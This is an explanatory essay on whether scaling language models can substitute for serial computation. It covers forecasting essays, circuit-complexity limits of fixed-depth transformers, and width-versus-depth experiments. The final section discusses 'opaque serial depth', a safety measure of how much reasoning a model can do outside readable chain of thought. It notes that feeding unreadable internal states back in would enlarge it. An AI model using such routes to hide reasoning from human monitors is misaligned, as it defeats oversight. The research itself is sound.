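# Can larger language models make up for a lack of iterative computation, and do human brains iterate without limit?

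## How a language model computes, and what the dispute is about

A large language model is a computer program that continues a text one small piece at a time. Its developers set up a large network of simple arithmetic operations and have it guess each next piece of an enormous quantity of text. After each guess, they adjust the numbers in the network to make the right piece a little more likely, so the program learns to continue text without anyone writing down the rules. The adjustable numbers are called parameters, and a model's size is usually measured by how many it has.

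A language model goes through the same number of processing steps for each piece of text it produces, however hard the question is. A person, it seems, can work on a hard problem for an hour and build on what they found in the first half hour. Since 2020, people who forecast AI have disagreed about whether this difference stands in the way of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Definitions of AGI vary, but it is roughly a system that can do the intellectual work that people do. Some forecasters expect more parameters and more training text to make up for the difference. Others hold that no increase in size can replace the ability to repeat a computation. Some doubt the comparison itself, because people without pen and paper do not keep up a long computation either.

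Gwern's *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) and Steven Byrnes's *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?* (2020) set out the opening positions in the dispute. Both essays discuss GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters and 96 layers that OpenAI announced in May 2020. Following one short input through the model is the easiest way to see what a layer is and why it matters that there are 96 of them.

### One forward pass

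Given the input "2+2=", the program first cuts it into tokens, which are words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks, and looks up a list of numbers for each token. The length of that list is the model's width. The lists then go through a series of layers. In the transformer, the usual design, each layer has two steps. In the attention step, the list at each position takes in a weighted mix of the lists at earlier positions, so the list at "=" now holds information about the two 2s and the plus sign. In the feed-forward step, the layer multiplies each position's list separately by large tables of parameters. The layer adds its results to the list that came in and passes the sum on. After the last layer, the program turns the list at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary and picks one that scores high, here presumably "4".

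This run through all the layers is a forward pass, and it produces one token. The number of layers it goes through in order is the model's depth. In symbols, let h(i, k) be the list at position i after layer k, and let F_k be the arithmetic of layer k. Then

h(i, k) = h(i, k−1) + F_k( h(1, k−1), …, h(i, k−1) ), for k = 1, 2, …, L.

Every term on the right-hand side comes from the layer below, so no path from the input to the output passes through more than L layers. In GPT-3, L is 96.

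If the input is instead the statement of a difficult theorem, followed by the question of whether it is true, it has more tokens than "2+2=", so the computer does more arithmetic in total. But it does the extra arithmetic in parallel across the token positions, so the token that answers "yes" or "no" still comes out after 96 layers, as the "4" did. A mathematician might need a month to prove the theorem, but the model can't use more layers to produce that one token.

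The dispute depends on the difference between a model's size, measured in parameters, and its depth, the number of layers it runs in sequence. In the standard design, each layer has about 12 × width² parameters. Attention uses four square tables of width² parameters each, and the feed-forward step uses two tables that are each four times as large. The whole model therefore has roughly 12 × depth × width² parameters. For GPT-3, with 96 layers and 175 billion parameters, this gives a width of a little over 12,000. Doubling the depth doubles both the parameters and the number of steps, while doubling the width quadruples the parameters without adding any steps. A model ten times as wide as another could therefore have a hundred times the parameters and the same depth.

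*Why I think strong general AI is coming soon*, an essay that puts the median date for AGI at about 2030, describes the restriction in terms of running time. A single run of GPT-3 takes constant time, so it cannot carry out internally any algorithm that needs longer for larger problems. Strictly, the number of layers is constant, while the total work grows with the length of the input. Computer scientists have worked out formally what such a restriction excludes. The essay says this partly explains why GPT-3 fails to divide large whole numbers in one go. However, Gwern points out that the way GPT-3 cuts numbers into tokens also hampers its arithmetic, and that just writing the numbers with commas markedly improves its five-digit addition, so a wrong answer can come from the format of the input rather than from too few steps.

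### The loop through written text

A language model's computation has one loop. After the model produces a token, the program appends it to the input and runs the whole forward pass again to produce the next one.

Later positions can use the lists that the model has already computed at earlier positions, but only one layer further up. For example, layer 60 at the new position uses what the earlier positions held after layer 59. A partial result formed at layer 80 therefore cannot go back to layer 1. Only the chosen token does, so this loop carries little information. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, one token carries less than 16 bits, while the list it was chosen from had some 12,000 numbers.

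Still, it removes the limit on the number of steps. If GPT-3 writes 1,000 tokens before it answers, it can pass results through up to 96,000 layers in sequence (1,000 × 96). Researchers call this intermediate text, which the model reads back before it answers, a chain of thought. A model that answers without one is answering at once, which papers label "no-CoT". In 2020 users were only beginning to notice that the difference mattered. Developers now routinely train models to write long chains of thought.

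The number of steps that must happen in order matters, as well as the total amount of arithmetic, because some work cannot be divided. Eight people can count a heap of ballots nearly eight times as fast as one person by working in parallel, since each can take a share and nobody has to wait. In serial computation, steps must wait for one another's results, as in a treasure hunt where each clue gives the location of the next, and eight people are no more use than one. Iteration is serial computation that applies the same operation again to its own result, as many times as the problem needs. The 96 layers of a forward pass are serial, but they do not iterate in this sense, because each layer has its own parameters and the number of layers does not change with the problem.

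Some problems that seem to need many steps can be solved in a few. Suppose someone wants the last digit of 7 to the power 1,000. The direct method takes 999 multiplications. But the last digits of the powers of 7 run 7, 9, 3, 1 and then repeat, so anyone who knows this can replace those multiplications with one division: 1,000 divided by 4 leaves no remainder, so the answer is 1. Much of forecasters' hope for larger models rests on the assumption that most intelligent work has similar shortcuts, which a network with enough parameters can learn. The treasure hunt has no such shortcut, unless one has memorised the hiding places.

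An external aid is anything outside the head or the network that stores intermediate results, such as paper, a computer, or the tokens a model has written. So a chain of thought is an external aid, even though the model produces it without help. A model that answers at once is like a person working in their head, while a model that uses a chain of thought is more like a person with a notepad.

### Gwern's hypothesis

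Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, took GPT-3 as evidence for the scaling hypothesis, an old minority view in AI research. He describes it as the idea that intelligence consists of simple neural units and learning algorithms applied to diverse experience at a scale that was then still out of reach. The strong form adds that once researchers have a design that scales, such as the attention step, they can more or less stop looking for others and train ever larger networks. On this view, more sophisticated behaviour appears because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data.

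GPT-3 seemed to fit. It was 117 times the size of GPT-2 and was trained only to predict the next word of internet text, yet it could take up a new task from a few examples in its input, which nobody had designed it to do. The blogger nostalgebraist objected in *larger language models may disappoint you* (nost, 2021) that the examples may only help the model identify which task the user has in mind. A hundred pairs of sentences cannot teach anyone French, so a model that translates after reading them must have learned French during training.

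Gwern argues that larger networks gain new abilities, and not just a bigger memory, because they contain a vast number of small sub-models that compete to predict the data. Sub-models that memorise learn quickly, so they predict best early in training. A network can probably store tens of thousands of worked additions in the space that a general procedure for addition would take up, but the internet contains far more sums than that. At some point memorising takes more space than the general procedure and predicts less well, so training shifts to the procedure. On this account, a model can learn to reason without a special design for it, but it needs data so varied that reasoning is the most compact way to predict it.

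Gwern then measures how far models still have to go in bits per character, the amount of information a predictor still lacks about each next letter. Pure guessing leaves 8 bits. Knowing which letters are common brings this down to about 5, and at about 2 a model's sentences start to make sense. He gives these figures as illustrations, not measurements. People get to about 0.7. The last few tenths of a bit depend on hard cases, such as keeping track of who in a story is dead, or knowing that ice cream in a freezer does not melt. To close the gap, a model would have to handle every such case as well as a person does.

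Gwern admits that this argument had never convinced him on its own. It felt like a magic trick. The required text might not exist, the required size might be absurd, or abstraction might need a different architecture. He found the argument more convincing as the predictions kept improving on schedule. He says little about iteration. He suspects that GPT-2 was "too small or shallow" for what GPT-3 could do, and he thinks that older recurrent networks, which feed their own state back into themselves, would probably have worked too. He wonders what recurrence might add to a later model, but says he does not know. The essay claims that size has so far made up for everything other than iteration that critics called missing. It never quite claims that size makes up for missing iteration, although people cite it for that view.

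nost broke the enthusiasts' case into steps, which helps to locate the weak one. More computing power and data keep reducing the prediction error. The error may fall all the way to the true randomness of text. A model at that floor would have a large share of all human abilities. And the abilities arrive early enough on the way down to matter. nost accepted everything except the last step: does a noticeably smarter model take ten times the resources, or 10 to the power 100 times? (Some months after writing the draft, nost no longer fully endorsed all of it.) The doubt has nothing to do with layers as such. But if text rarely depends on long serial reasoning, then that ability could sit in the final sliver of error, and models could improve for a long time without reaching it.

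### Byrnes's objection

Byrnes, who writes on AI safety and neuroscience, started from the computer scientist Rich Sutton's "Bitter Lesson", which the scaling camp likes to cite. The lesson is that general methods which make good use of computation tend to beat methods that build in human knowledge. Byrnes agrees, but points out that a method can make good use of computation and still fail to solve a given problem, however much computation it gets. His example is the plain network in which every unit connects to every unit of the next layer. It is very general, but he thinks no amount of computing power makes it do what a transformer does.

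Byrnes thinks of human understanding as a search through possible explanations for one that fits, and such a search gets better the longer it runs. For example, someone might stare at a photograph of a camouflaged animal for a minute before seeing it. A transformer's fixed number of layers would limit how long it could search. Byrnes writes that if a transformer more or less reproduces the first 100 milliseconds of the brain's search, it can never do more than that.

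A commenter under the post pointed out that GPT-3 sometimes corrected a wrong answer after working through the question in writing, so written text might supply the missing steps. Byrnes agreed to some extent, but said that when the model reads its own note back, it may need 30 layers just to recover the idea behind it, leaving too few to build on it. Someone then asked why the remaining 66 layers would not be enough, and what would happen in a model with many more. Byrnes granted that each added layer lets the model go further beyond its training data. But he wrote that inventing a new gadget might take 500 insights about how the parts affect one another, what happens under different conditions, and where the design breaks. These probably do not come in parallel, because one has to understand many of them before finding the others. He therefore still expected some limit, though he was not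 sure there would be one for a model with recurrence.

The 30 layers and the 500 insights are illustrations, and nobody in the exchange had measured anything. Byrnes also makes two complaints without separating them. The first is that a forward pass is too short. The second is that the model retains nothing it works out, because its parameters do not change while it is in use. He thought a model could build far on a new idea only after the idea had gone into the parameters. Longer computation would address the first complaint, but it is less clear that it would address the second, which is about learning.

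Byrnes marked the post "Very low confidence", said he had almost deleted it, and in 2023 added a notice that readers should not assume he still agreed with most of it. The post is still useful as an early and clear statement of the worry. Another commenter proposed making the network deeper or more recurrent, which he regarded as equivalent because a recurrent network's repetitions can be written out as layers. But if more depth is the solution, then the number of steps does matter, and adding parameters helps only where it also adds steps.

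### Three questions

"Can scaling get there?" can mean at least three things, and people on both sides slide between them.

One reading of the question is whether size alone can make up for a lack of iteration within one forward pass, when the model answers at once. Byrnes's 100-millisecond figure is relevant here. The shortcuts are too, since a larger model may have stored the answer, or a quick route to it, where a smaller one would have to compute it.

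Another version of the question is whether size is enough when the model can also write down its steps. The number of layers is then no longer a hard limit. The remaining doubts are whether tokens carry enough of an idea from one pass to the next, and whether a model learns to write the tokens that help. Someone can easily believe that size is enough with written steps but not without them. *Why I think strong general AI is coming soon* calls transformers fundamentally limited but still predicts AGI in the near future. Evidence that a model fails when it answers at once does little to refute such a forecast.

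Another response is to ask whether human-level ability requires unlimited iteration. Sceptics have tended to assume that people can iterate without limit. *How I'm thinking about GPT-N* (2022), for instance, contrasts people with OpenAI's code-writing model Codex, which did badly at chaining simple operations together. According to the essay, a person who can accurately chain two operations can also chain a long sequence of them. The essay cites no experiment to support this claim about people, and does not specify whether they may use paper. Commenters under Byrnes's post had already objected that people are also poor at doing long computations in their heads. If the commenters are right, a model that cannot iterate without limit might fall short of an ideal reasoner but still match a person.

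## What a fixed number of layers rules out

In 2020, Byrnes argued from intuition alone that a fixed number of layers must limit what a transformer can work out. Computer scientists have since proved theorems about this using circuit complexity, a branch of mathematics that sorts problems by how large and how deep a circuit must be to solve them. The theorems support Byrnes's worry about models that answer at once, but they establish less about any actual model than they first appear to.

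### Circuits, and the classes TC0, NC1 and P

A circuit here is a network of simple parts called gates. Bits enter at one end, each gate turns several bits into one, and the last gate outputs the answer, 1 for yes or 0 for no. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only when all its inputs are 1. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the answer. Gates that don't need one another's outputs can work at the same time, so depth measures how long the circuit takes.

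A circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so solving a problem for every input length n requires a family of circuits, one for each n. The problem's complexity class depends on how fast the circuits' depth and size must grow with n.

TC0 is the class of problems that can be solved by circuits of constant depth and polynomial size built with threshold gates. Constant depth means that the circuit for a million bits has no more levels than the circuit for ten. Polynomial size means that, for an input of n bits, the number of gates may grow like n² or n³ but not like 2ⁿ. A threshold gate counts how many of its inputs are 1 and compares the count with a fixed number, so a single gate can decide a majority vote.

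In NC1, depth can grow with the logarithm of n, so each doubling of the input adds a fixed number of levels, but each gate has at most two inputs. P is the class of problems that an ordinary program can solve in a polynomial number of steps. TC0 is contained in NC1, which is contained in P. Most specialists believe that each class is larger than the one inside it, but nobody has proved it.

### Why a transformer stays inside TC0

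Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0 when it answers immediately. This is because threshold circuits can do a layer's arithmetic (multiplying numbers, adding long lists of them, and dividing) at constant depth, even for very long numbers, as Chiang (2024) explains in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0*. Each layer therefore corresponds to a block of gates of fixed depth. Stacking 96 such blocks gives a deeper circuit, but its depth is still fixed, because the number of layers does not change with the input. Adding parameters to a layer makes its block wider but doesn't add depth.

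Division is on Chiang's list, which counts against one argument in the forecasting debate. *Why I think strong general AI is coming soon* attributed GPT-3's failure to divide large whole numbers in one go partly to its constant running time. Long division as taught in school is serial, but there is a parallel method that needs only constant depth. So the theorem gives no reason why a sufficiently large transformer should fail at division, though training may still not find the parallel method.

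Merrill and Sabharwal's proof depends on how precisely the model stores its numbers. A number with infinitely many digits could hold unlimited information, and earlier researchers had shown that a transformer with infinite precision could in principle perform any computation. Merrill and Sabharwal instead allow each number about log n bits for an input of length n, enough to point to any position in the input. Real models use a fixed 16 or 32 bits. Chiang later proved that the limit holds even when the number of bits grows as a polynomial in n.

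The proof also shows that the circuits are uniform, meaning that one program with very little memory can print the circuit for any input length. Without this condition, circuits for different lengths could have unrelated designs, with answers built into the wiring, even answers to problems that no algorithm can solve. Uniformity suits a language model, which uses the same parameters for inputs of any length. Merrill and Sabharwal later proved the result for an even stricter kind of uniformity, according to the survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023).

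The theorem applies only to an answer produced in a single forward pass. Other theorems cover chains of thought, where the model takes its own output as further input.

The argument so far does not depend on a conjecture. But to name a problem that transformers cannot solve, we need one outside TC0, and Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) point out in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* that no problem in P is known for certain to be outside it. Researchers usually assume that TC0 and NC1 differ, which Liu and Lee (2026) still describe as a widely held conjecture in *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?*. If it is true, a fixed-depth transformer cannot solve the hardest problems in NC1, called NC1-complete. Any problem in NC1 can be converted into one of these, so a constant-depth method for one of them would give a constant-depth method for every problem in NC1.

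Chiang's example is a logical formula such as "(0 and not 1) or (not 0 and 1)". A transformer can check that the brackets match in a formula of any length, but working out whether the formula is true is NC1-complete.

State-space models, a rival to transformers, have the same limit, even though they carry a running state from token to token and so appear to iterate. Merrill and colleagues proved that the common ones, including Mamba, are also in TC0. If the conjecture holds, an old-fashioned recurrent network with a single layer can solve problems that these models cannot. Developers can train transformers at enormous scale because the computer handles all positions in parallel. Merrill and Sabharwal suspect that this parallelism also causes the limit, and that any equally parallel design would share it, though they call the idea speculative.

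### Five cups

The standard example of an NC1-complete problem is a version of the shell game. Someone hides a ball under one of five identical cups and then swaps two cups at a time. The problem is to determine where the ball is after n swaps.

Following the ball takes n steps, one after another. A group of people with a list of the swaps can finish sooner. Suppose the cups at places 1 and 3 on the table are swapped, then those at 3 and 5, then 2 and 4, then 2 and 5. One person works out that the first two swaps move the cup at 1 to 5, the cup at 5 to 3 and the cup at 3 to 1. Meanwhile, another works out that the last two move the cup at 2 to 4, the cup at 4 to 5 and the cup at 5 to 2. Combining the two results gives the effect of all four swaps. For example, a ball that starts at 1 goes to 5 and then to 2.

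Five cups have only 120 possible arrangements, so combining two results takes the same small amount of work however many swaps each result represents. Combining in pairs reduces eight swaps to four results, then two, then one, which takes 3 rounds. It takes 10 rounds for 1,024 swaps and 20 for about a million. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of swaps, which puts the problem in NC1. A constant number of rounds would be enough only if TC0 and NC1 were the same.

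Small changes make the problem much easier. With two cups, the answer depends only on whether the number of swaps is odd or even, which a constant-depth threshold circuit can compute. Liu and Lee's hardness proof needs at least five cups, and they note that shortcuts may exist for three or four. If the cups have different colours, one can ignore the swaps and look for the right cup at the end.

Merrill and colleagues find the five-cup problem inside other tasks, such as following chess moves, swapping the values of variables in a computer program, or keeping track of who holds which coin in a story. Their chess result holds when each move gives only the starting and ending squares, but notation that also names the piece may be easier to follow. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) uses rearrangements of objects as a test case because other tracking problems in the family can be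 converted into rearrangement problems.

### Repeated squaring

Other problems seem to have no shortcut like the pairing trick. One example is squaring a number, keeping only the remainder after dividing by some fixed number N, and repeating. If N is 77 and the starting number is 2, the results are 4, 16, 25, 9, and then 4 again. They repeat every four squarings, and 1,024 is a multiple of four, so the result after 1,024 squarings is 9.

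Suppose N has several hundred digits and is the product of two large secret primes. For a typical starting number, the circle is far too long to find, and nobody knows a method much faster than doing the squarings in turn. So 1,024 squarings take about 1,024 steps, and a million take about a million. Cryptographers use this to build puzzles that can't be solved before a set time, however many computers someone uses.

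Squaring a number 512 times raises it to the power 2⁵¹². The combined result of the cup swaps is as easy to use as a single swap, but computing this power still takes 512 squarings. A wide circuit can skip a few steps, because constant-depth circuits can multiply many numbers together at once. For example, it can get the effect of ten squarings by multiplying 1,024 copies of the number. But each additional squaring doubles the number of copies, so doing all 512 at once would take 2⁵¹² copies.

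Nobody has proved that a better shortcut doesn't exist. Someone who knows the two prime factors of N already has one, and for an N of about 600 digits it replaces a million squarings with a few thousand multiplications. "Inherently serial" therefore usually means that nobody has found a shortcut and that there are theoretical reasons to doubt one exists.

Adding layers helps much more with the cup problem than with repeated squaring. No fixed number of layers can solve the cup problem for arbitrarily long inputs, but a modest number can handle long ones. For repeated squaring, the number of layers needed grows roughly as fast as the problem.

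### Adding width and adding depth

Supporters of scaling could reply that real developers build bigger models instead of keeping the model fixed. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) asked what happens when the model grows with the input.

A model with a fixed number of layers remains in TC0 even if its width grows as a polynomial in n. Adding a polynomial number of filler tokens, which have no content but give the model more positions to compute in, does not change this. So, if the conjecture holds, a fixed-depth model that solved the cup problem for every n would need its width to grow faster than any polynomial.

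A small increase in depth is enough to escape. Merrill and Sabharwal show how to build a transformer that answers the cup question for n swaps with

4 × ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For 1,024 swaps this gives 45 layers. Doubling the number of swaps adds only four more. The construction works for every problem that a machine with a fixed number of internal states could solve by reading the input once. To follow the ball, such a machine needs only five states, one for each place where the ball might be.

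They also deal with connectivity: given n towns and the roads between them, is there a route from one town to another? This is the same doubling trick with routes in place of swaps. Let B(k, i, j) be true if a route of at most 2ᵏ roads leads from town i to town j. Then

B(k+1, i, j) is true if, for some town m, both B(k, i, m) and B(k, m, j) are true.

About log₂ n rounds are enough to answer the question. In this construction, the model also needs n³ filler tokens to check every possible middle town m, or a million tokens for 100 towns, so it uses less depth but a great deal more width.

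Some problems probably need more than logarithmic depth. One is computing a circuit's output from a description of its gates and its input bits. This problem is P-complete, meaning that any other problem in P can be converted into it. A transformer of logarithmic depth could solve it only if every problem in P had a fast parallel method, which most specialists doubt.

Training may not find suitable parameters even when a proof shows that they exist, so Merrill and Sabharwal trained small transformers on a restricted form of the five-object problem, using 100 million sequences for each. The researchers measured the longest sequence that the best model of each depth and width could follow with at least 95% accuracy. Lines fitted to their results give a length of about 23 for 6 layers and a width of 512. Doubling the width to 1,024 raises the length to about 30, while quadrupling the layers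 to 24 instead raises it to about 310, although both changes multiply the number of parameters by roughly four.

Merrill and Sabharwal trained models of only four different widths, all with 6 layers, so their fitted line for width in particular may not hold far beyond that range. But their results are fairly direct evidence, from trained models and not just theory, that a given number of extra parameters can help much more when they add depth than when they add width. They chose a task that would bring out this difference, and they say that width may matter more for problems that depend on knowledge or split easily into parallel parts.

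### The lookup table

The only exception to the width theorem is an exponentially large model. A circuit that large could store the answer to every possible input up to any fixed length. It would compare the input with all the entries at once and output the matching answer, with no iteration and almost no depth.

Five cups allow ten different swaps. A table covering every sequence of 8 swaps has 100 million entries, far fewer than GPT-3's 175 billion parameters. For 12 swaps it has a trillion entries, and for 1,024 swaps it has 10¹⁰²⁴.

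A model could also use smaller tables to save some of the rounds. Combining arrangements in pairs takes a table of 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries and 10 rounds for 1,024 swaps. Combining them four at a time cuts the rounds to 5 but takes about 207 million entries. Getting down to 2 rounds would mean combining 32 at a time, which takes more than 10⁶⁶ entries. A fairly small increase in size can therefore replace some steps, but the size needed rises very steeply after that.

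In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) make the same point about the universal approximation theorem. The theorem shows that a three-layer network can approximate any continuous function, but it assumes unlimited width. They add that exponentially many parameters would need exponentially many training examples. Nobody could collect that many, so relying on width is of little practical use for long problems, though it may be of considerable use for short ones.

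### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Liu and colleagues hypothesize that for many important problems, including reasoning, decision-making and predicting how systems change, more parallel computation will not be enough, and progress needs more serial computation. They object that papers on scaling usually report one figure for parameters and one for total computation, as though width and depth were interchangeable. They compare many easy Sudoku puzzles, where a solver can fill in many blanks at the same time, with a single hard one that takes the same total work but in sequence.

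Their definition of "inherently serial" is stricter than being outside TC0. A problem counts as parallel if circuits of polynomial size can solve it with a depth that grows like some power of log n. The five-cup problem therefore counts as parallel, although no fixed-depth transformer can solve it in general if the conjecture holds. They assume that some problems in P are inherently serial, which most specialists believe but nobody has proved.

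The hypothesis covers four kinds of problem: cellular automata, the mechanics of many moving bodies, sequential decisions, and mathematical question answering. A cellular automaton is a row of cells that changes step by step according to a local rule. In Rule 110, each cell is black or white, and its next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. With a suitable starting row, Rule 110 can carry out any computation, so a general shortcut for predicting a distant row would be a shortcut for computation in general. The argument about moving bodies is similar, because idealised billiard balls bouncing off one another and off walls can also act as a computer. For sequential decisions, Liu and colleagues prove that certain problems require serial computation to make good decisions.

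They acknowledge that a problem may be serial in the worst case while most instances that come up in practice have a parallel solution. In Rule 110, for example, an entirely white row stays white forever, so anyone can predict its millionth successor immediately. They also acknowledge that a parallel method may find an approximate answer that is good enough, and that for problems harder than those in P, the main obstacle is the amount of computation, whether or not it is serial.

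These concessions most weaken the claim about mathematics, which is the item on the list most important for AGI. Exam questions are not worst cases, because examiners write them so that a student can answer them in a few minutes, often by spotting a trick that avoids a long calculation. Research mathematics is a better candidate for a worst case, since a proof may depend on a long chain of discoveries, as Byrnes thought an invention does. But a problem that mathematicians solve in sequence may still have a shorter route, so the hypothesis remains unproven.

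### Bounded inputs

All these complexity classes describe what happens as inputs grow without limit. If inputs have a maximum length, every yes-or-no problem about them is in TC0, because a finite table can hold all the answers. So a problem being outside TC0 does not imply that any particular model will fail on a 500-token question. Merrill and Sabharwal say that their negative results apply to large enough inputs and mostly to exact answers. Prada and Mali (2025), in *Circuit Complexity From Physical Constraints*, complain more generally that the standard classes provide little practical information. For example, polynomial size includes circuits with n¹⁰⁰ gates, which nobody could build, as well as circuits with n² gates.

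GPT-3 had 96 layers and could read 2,048 tokens. If each token describes one swap, then by the formula in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, 49 layers are enough for the longest list of swaps GPT-3 could read. The construction uses a slightly idealised form of attention, and there is no reason to think that GPT-3 learned anything like it. But the number of layers did not make the task impossible, so if GPT-3 failed at it, the more likely explanation is what it had learned.

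Models can fail at tasks in this family for different reasons. Liu and Lee showed leading video models a shell game with three identical cups and five swaps. All of them scored close to one in three, the rate for guessing, and Gemini-3-Pro scored 34%. Accuracy dropped sharply after a single swap. The NC1 theorem does not imply any of these results, because it requires five objects and unlimited swaps. Models that wrote out their reasoning also did badly, often because they misread the video and described swaps that had not happened. Extra reasoning steps would not correct those misreadings.

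*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) proves a theorem that does not depend on any conjecture. It gives actual numbers, which makes it more useful here than a theorem about complexity classes. The theorem is about a task that resembles a treasure hunt with L clues, each of which is a long table. At each table, the searcher uses the result from the previous clue and a number given in the question to look up an entry. The text lists the tables from last to first, followed by the question.

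The order matters because each position can attend only to earlier ones, so when the model processes the table for the last clue, it can't use the later question that determines which entry is needed. The model also can't pass on the whole table, because each layer can move only a limited number of bits. Chen and colleagues treat each layer as a round of messages between people who each hold one part of the text, and show that after L rounds the person with the question still lacks information needed to answer it. A very small model can do the task with one more layer.

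A network in which every position can see the whole text needs only about log L layers for the same task. So the theorem depends on each position seeing only the text before it, as well as on depth.

In symbols, a model with L layers fails at the task whenever

H × d × p ≤ n^(1/2^(4L)),

where H is the number of attention units in a layer, d is how many numbers each unit handles, p is the number of bits per number, and n is the length of the input. The exponent is 1/16 for one layer and 1/256 for two, and it shrinks by another factor of 16 with every further layer. For a model of realistic depth, n must therefore be enormous before the right-hand side is larger than even a small model's bandwidth.

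In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Kurtulush (2026) calculated how long an input must be before the theorem guarantees failure. For Qwen-2.5-7B, an openly available model with 28 layers and an H × d × p of 57,344, the threshold is about 10^(10^34.4) tokens, a 1 followed by more than 10³⁴ zeros. For the larger Qwen-2.5-32B, with 64 layers, it is about 10^(10^77.8). The study's test questions are about 100 to 1,000 tokens long. Even for a single-layer model with the smaller model's bandwidth, the threshold would be about 10⁷⁶ tokens.

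The theorem leaves open whether the Qwen models can follow a long treasure hunt in one pass, at least for any length that a computer could store. Kurtulush therefore treats it as a reason to run experiments rather than a prediction of their results.

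## How far more parameters can stand in for more steps

Larger models tend to have more layers, and each added layer is another step, so scaling could ease the limits of a fixed number of layers. People who bet on scaling expect later models to have more layers than GPT-3's 96, and so to be more iterative in effect. But depth grows much more slowly than the number of parameters, and trained models may not use the added layers to carry a computation further.

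### How depth grows with size

In the standard design, a model with L layers and a width of d has

parameters ≈ 12 × L × d².

GPT-3 has a width of 12,288, so the formula gives 12 × 96 × 12,288², or about 174 billion parameters. Most of the difference from the official 175 billion is the table that holds a starting list for each token in the vocabulary.

Now suppose developers keep the ratio of width to depth constant as they build larger models. If r is that ratio, then d = r × L, and

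parameters ≈ 12 × r² × L³.

If the ratio r of a model's width to its number of layers stays fixed, depth grows only as the cube root of the number of parameters, so having ten times as many layers requires a thousand times as many parameters. GPT-3 has 96 layers and an r of 128. A model a thousand times larger with the same r would have 174 trillion parameters and 960 layers. GPT-3 already runs 960 layers in sequence when it writes ten tokens, because it runs all 96 layers for each token.

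Developers have often added even less depth than this. GPT-3 has about 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2 but only twice as many layers (96 versus 48). Almost all of the difference in size comes from width, which grew nearly eightfold from the roughly 1,600 that the formula gives for GPT-2. With GPT-2's proportions, GPT-3 would have about 235 layers. If depth only doubled with every 117-fold increase in parameters, a thousandfold increase would give less than three times the depth.

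Larger models sometimes have no more layers than smaller ones. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) lists the number of layers in the Qwen-2.5 models. The versions with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters both have 28, so the larger one has more than four times the parameters but no additional steps. The 14-billion version has 48 layers and the 32-billion version has 64.

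### Opaque serial depth

Counting layers is a crude way to count a model's steps, because each layer does many operations in sequence and designs differ in what they put into a layer. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind propose a finer measure in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026). They define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do between two outputs that people can read. An ordinary language model produces a readable token after every forward pass, so its opaque serial depth is the depth of one pass. The researchers want the measure for safety reasons. If a task needs more steps than one pass can hold, the model has to write down some of its reasoning, where people can check it.

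The measure treats the model as a circuit whose wires carry numbers instead of bits. Each gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a simple function to one number. The model's depth is the depth of the shallowest circuit that does the same computation. The circuit's size is limited to a polynomial in the number of parameters, since otherwise a giant lookup table would make every model look shallow.

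Finding the shallowest circuit is usually hopeless. However, any circuit that does the computation gives an upper bound, so it is enough to write down the obvious one and count the gates on its longest path. The only complication is adding up long lists. A gate takes at most two numbers, so a circuit has to combine n numbers in pairs, like the cup swaps, which takes log₂ n levels, rounded up. (The threshold gates behind TC0 have no such restriction, which is why a transformer has constant depth there but a depth that grows slowly with the input here.)

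Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate the depth of a tiny network with one input, two middle layers of four units each, and one output. Each unit in the first middle layer multiplies the input by a parameter and replaces a negative result with zero, which takes 2 steps. Each unit in the second middle layer multiplies four numbers by parameters at the same time (1 step), adds the products in pairs (2 steps) and replaces a negative sum with zero (1 step), which takes 4 steps in total. The output unit multiplies and adds in the same way but doesn't replace negatives, so it takes 3 steps. The network's depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

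The same method works for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. The smallest has 26 layers and a width of 1,152. Multiplying a list of that width by a table takes 1 step for the products and 11 for the sums. In 22 of the layers, attention reaches back at most 512 tokens, and the longest path through such a layer has 169 steps. In the other four, attention covers the whole input of T tokens, and the path has 151 + 2 × log₂ T steps. With the steps for looking up the input token and scoring the vocabulary at the end, the total is

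4,370 + 8 × log₂ T.

The longest input this model accepts has about 32,000 tokens, for which log₂ T is about 15, so the bound is 4,490. Brown-Cohen and colleagues did the same for the larger models:

| Model | Layers | Width | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 1,152 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 2,560 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 3,840 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 5,376 | 11,662 |

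The largest model has about 27 times the parameters of the smallest and 2.6 times the depth. Nearly all of the extra depth comes from having 2.4 times as many layers. Depth grows only logarithmically with width, because a wider layer mostly means longer sums. Doubling the width adds about 8 steps to a layer that already has about 170, but quadruples the layer's parameters.

A step here is a single addition or multiplication, so 11,662 steps amount to far fewer than 11,662 inferences. The figures are also upper bounds on what the design allows, and a trained model may do much less. They are more useful for comparing designs. For example, a model could feed its final list of numbers back into itself instead of writing a token. If people can't read those lists, each return adds another full pass to the opaque depth. With a hundred returns, Gemma 3 1B's bound would be roughly 450,000, far more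 than any realistic increase in size would give it.

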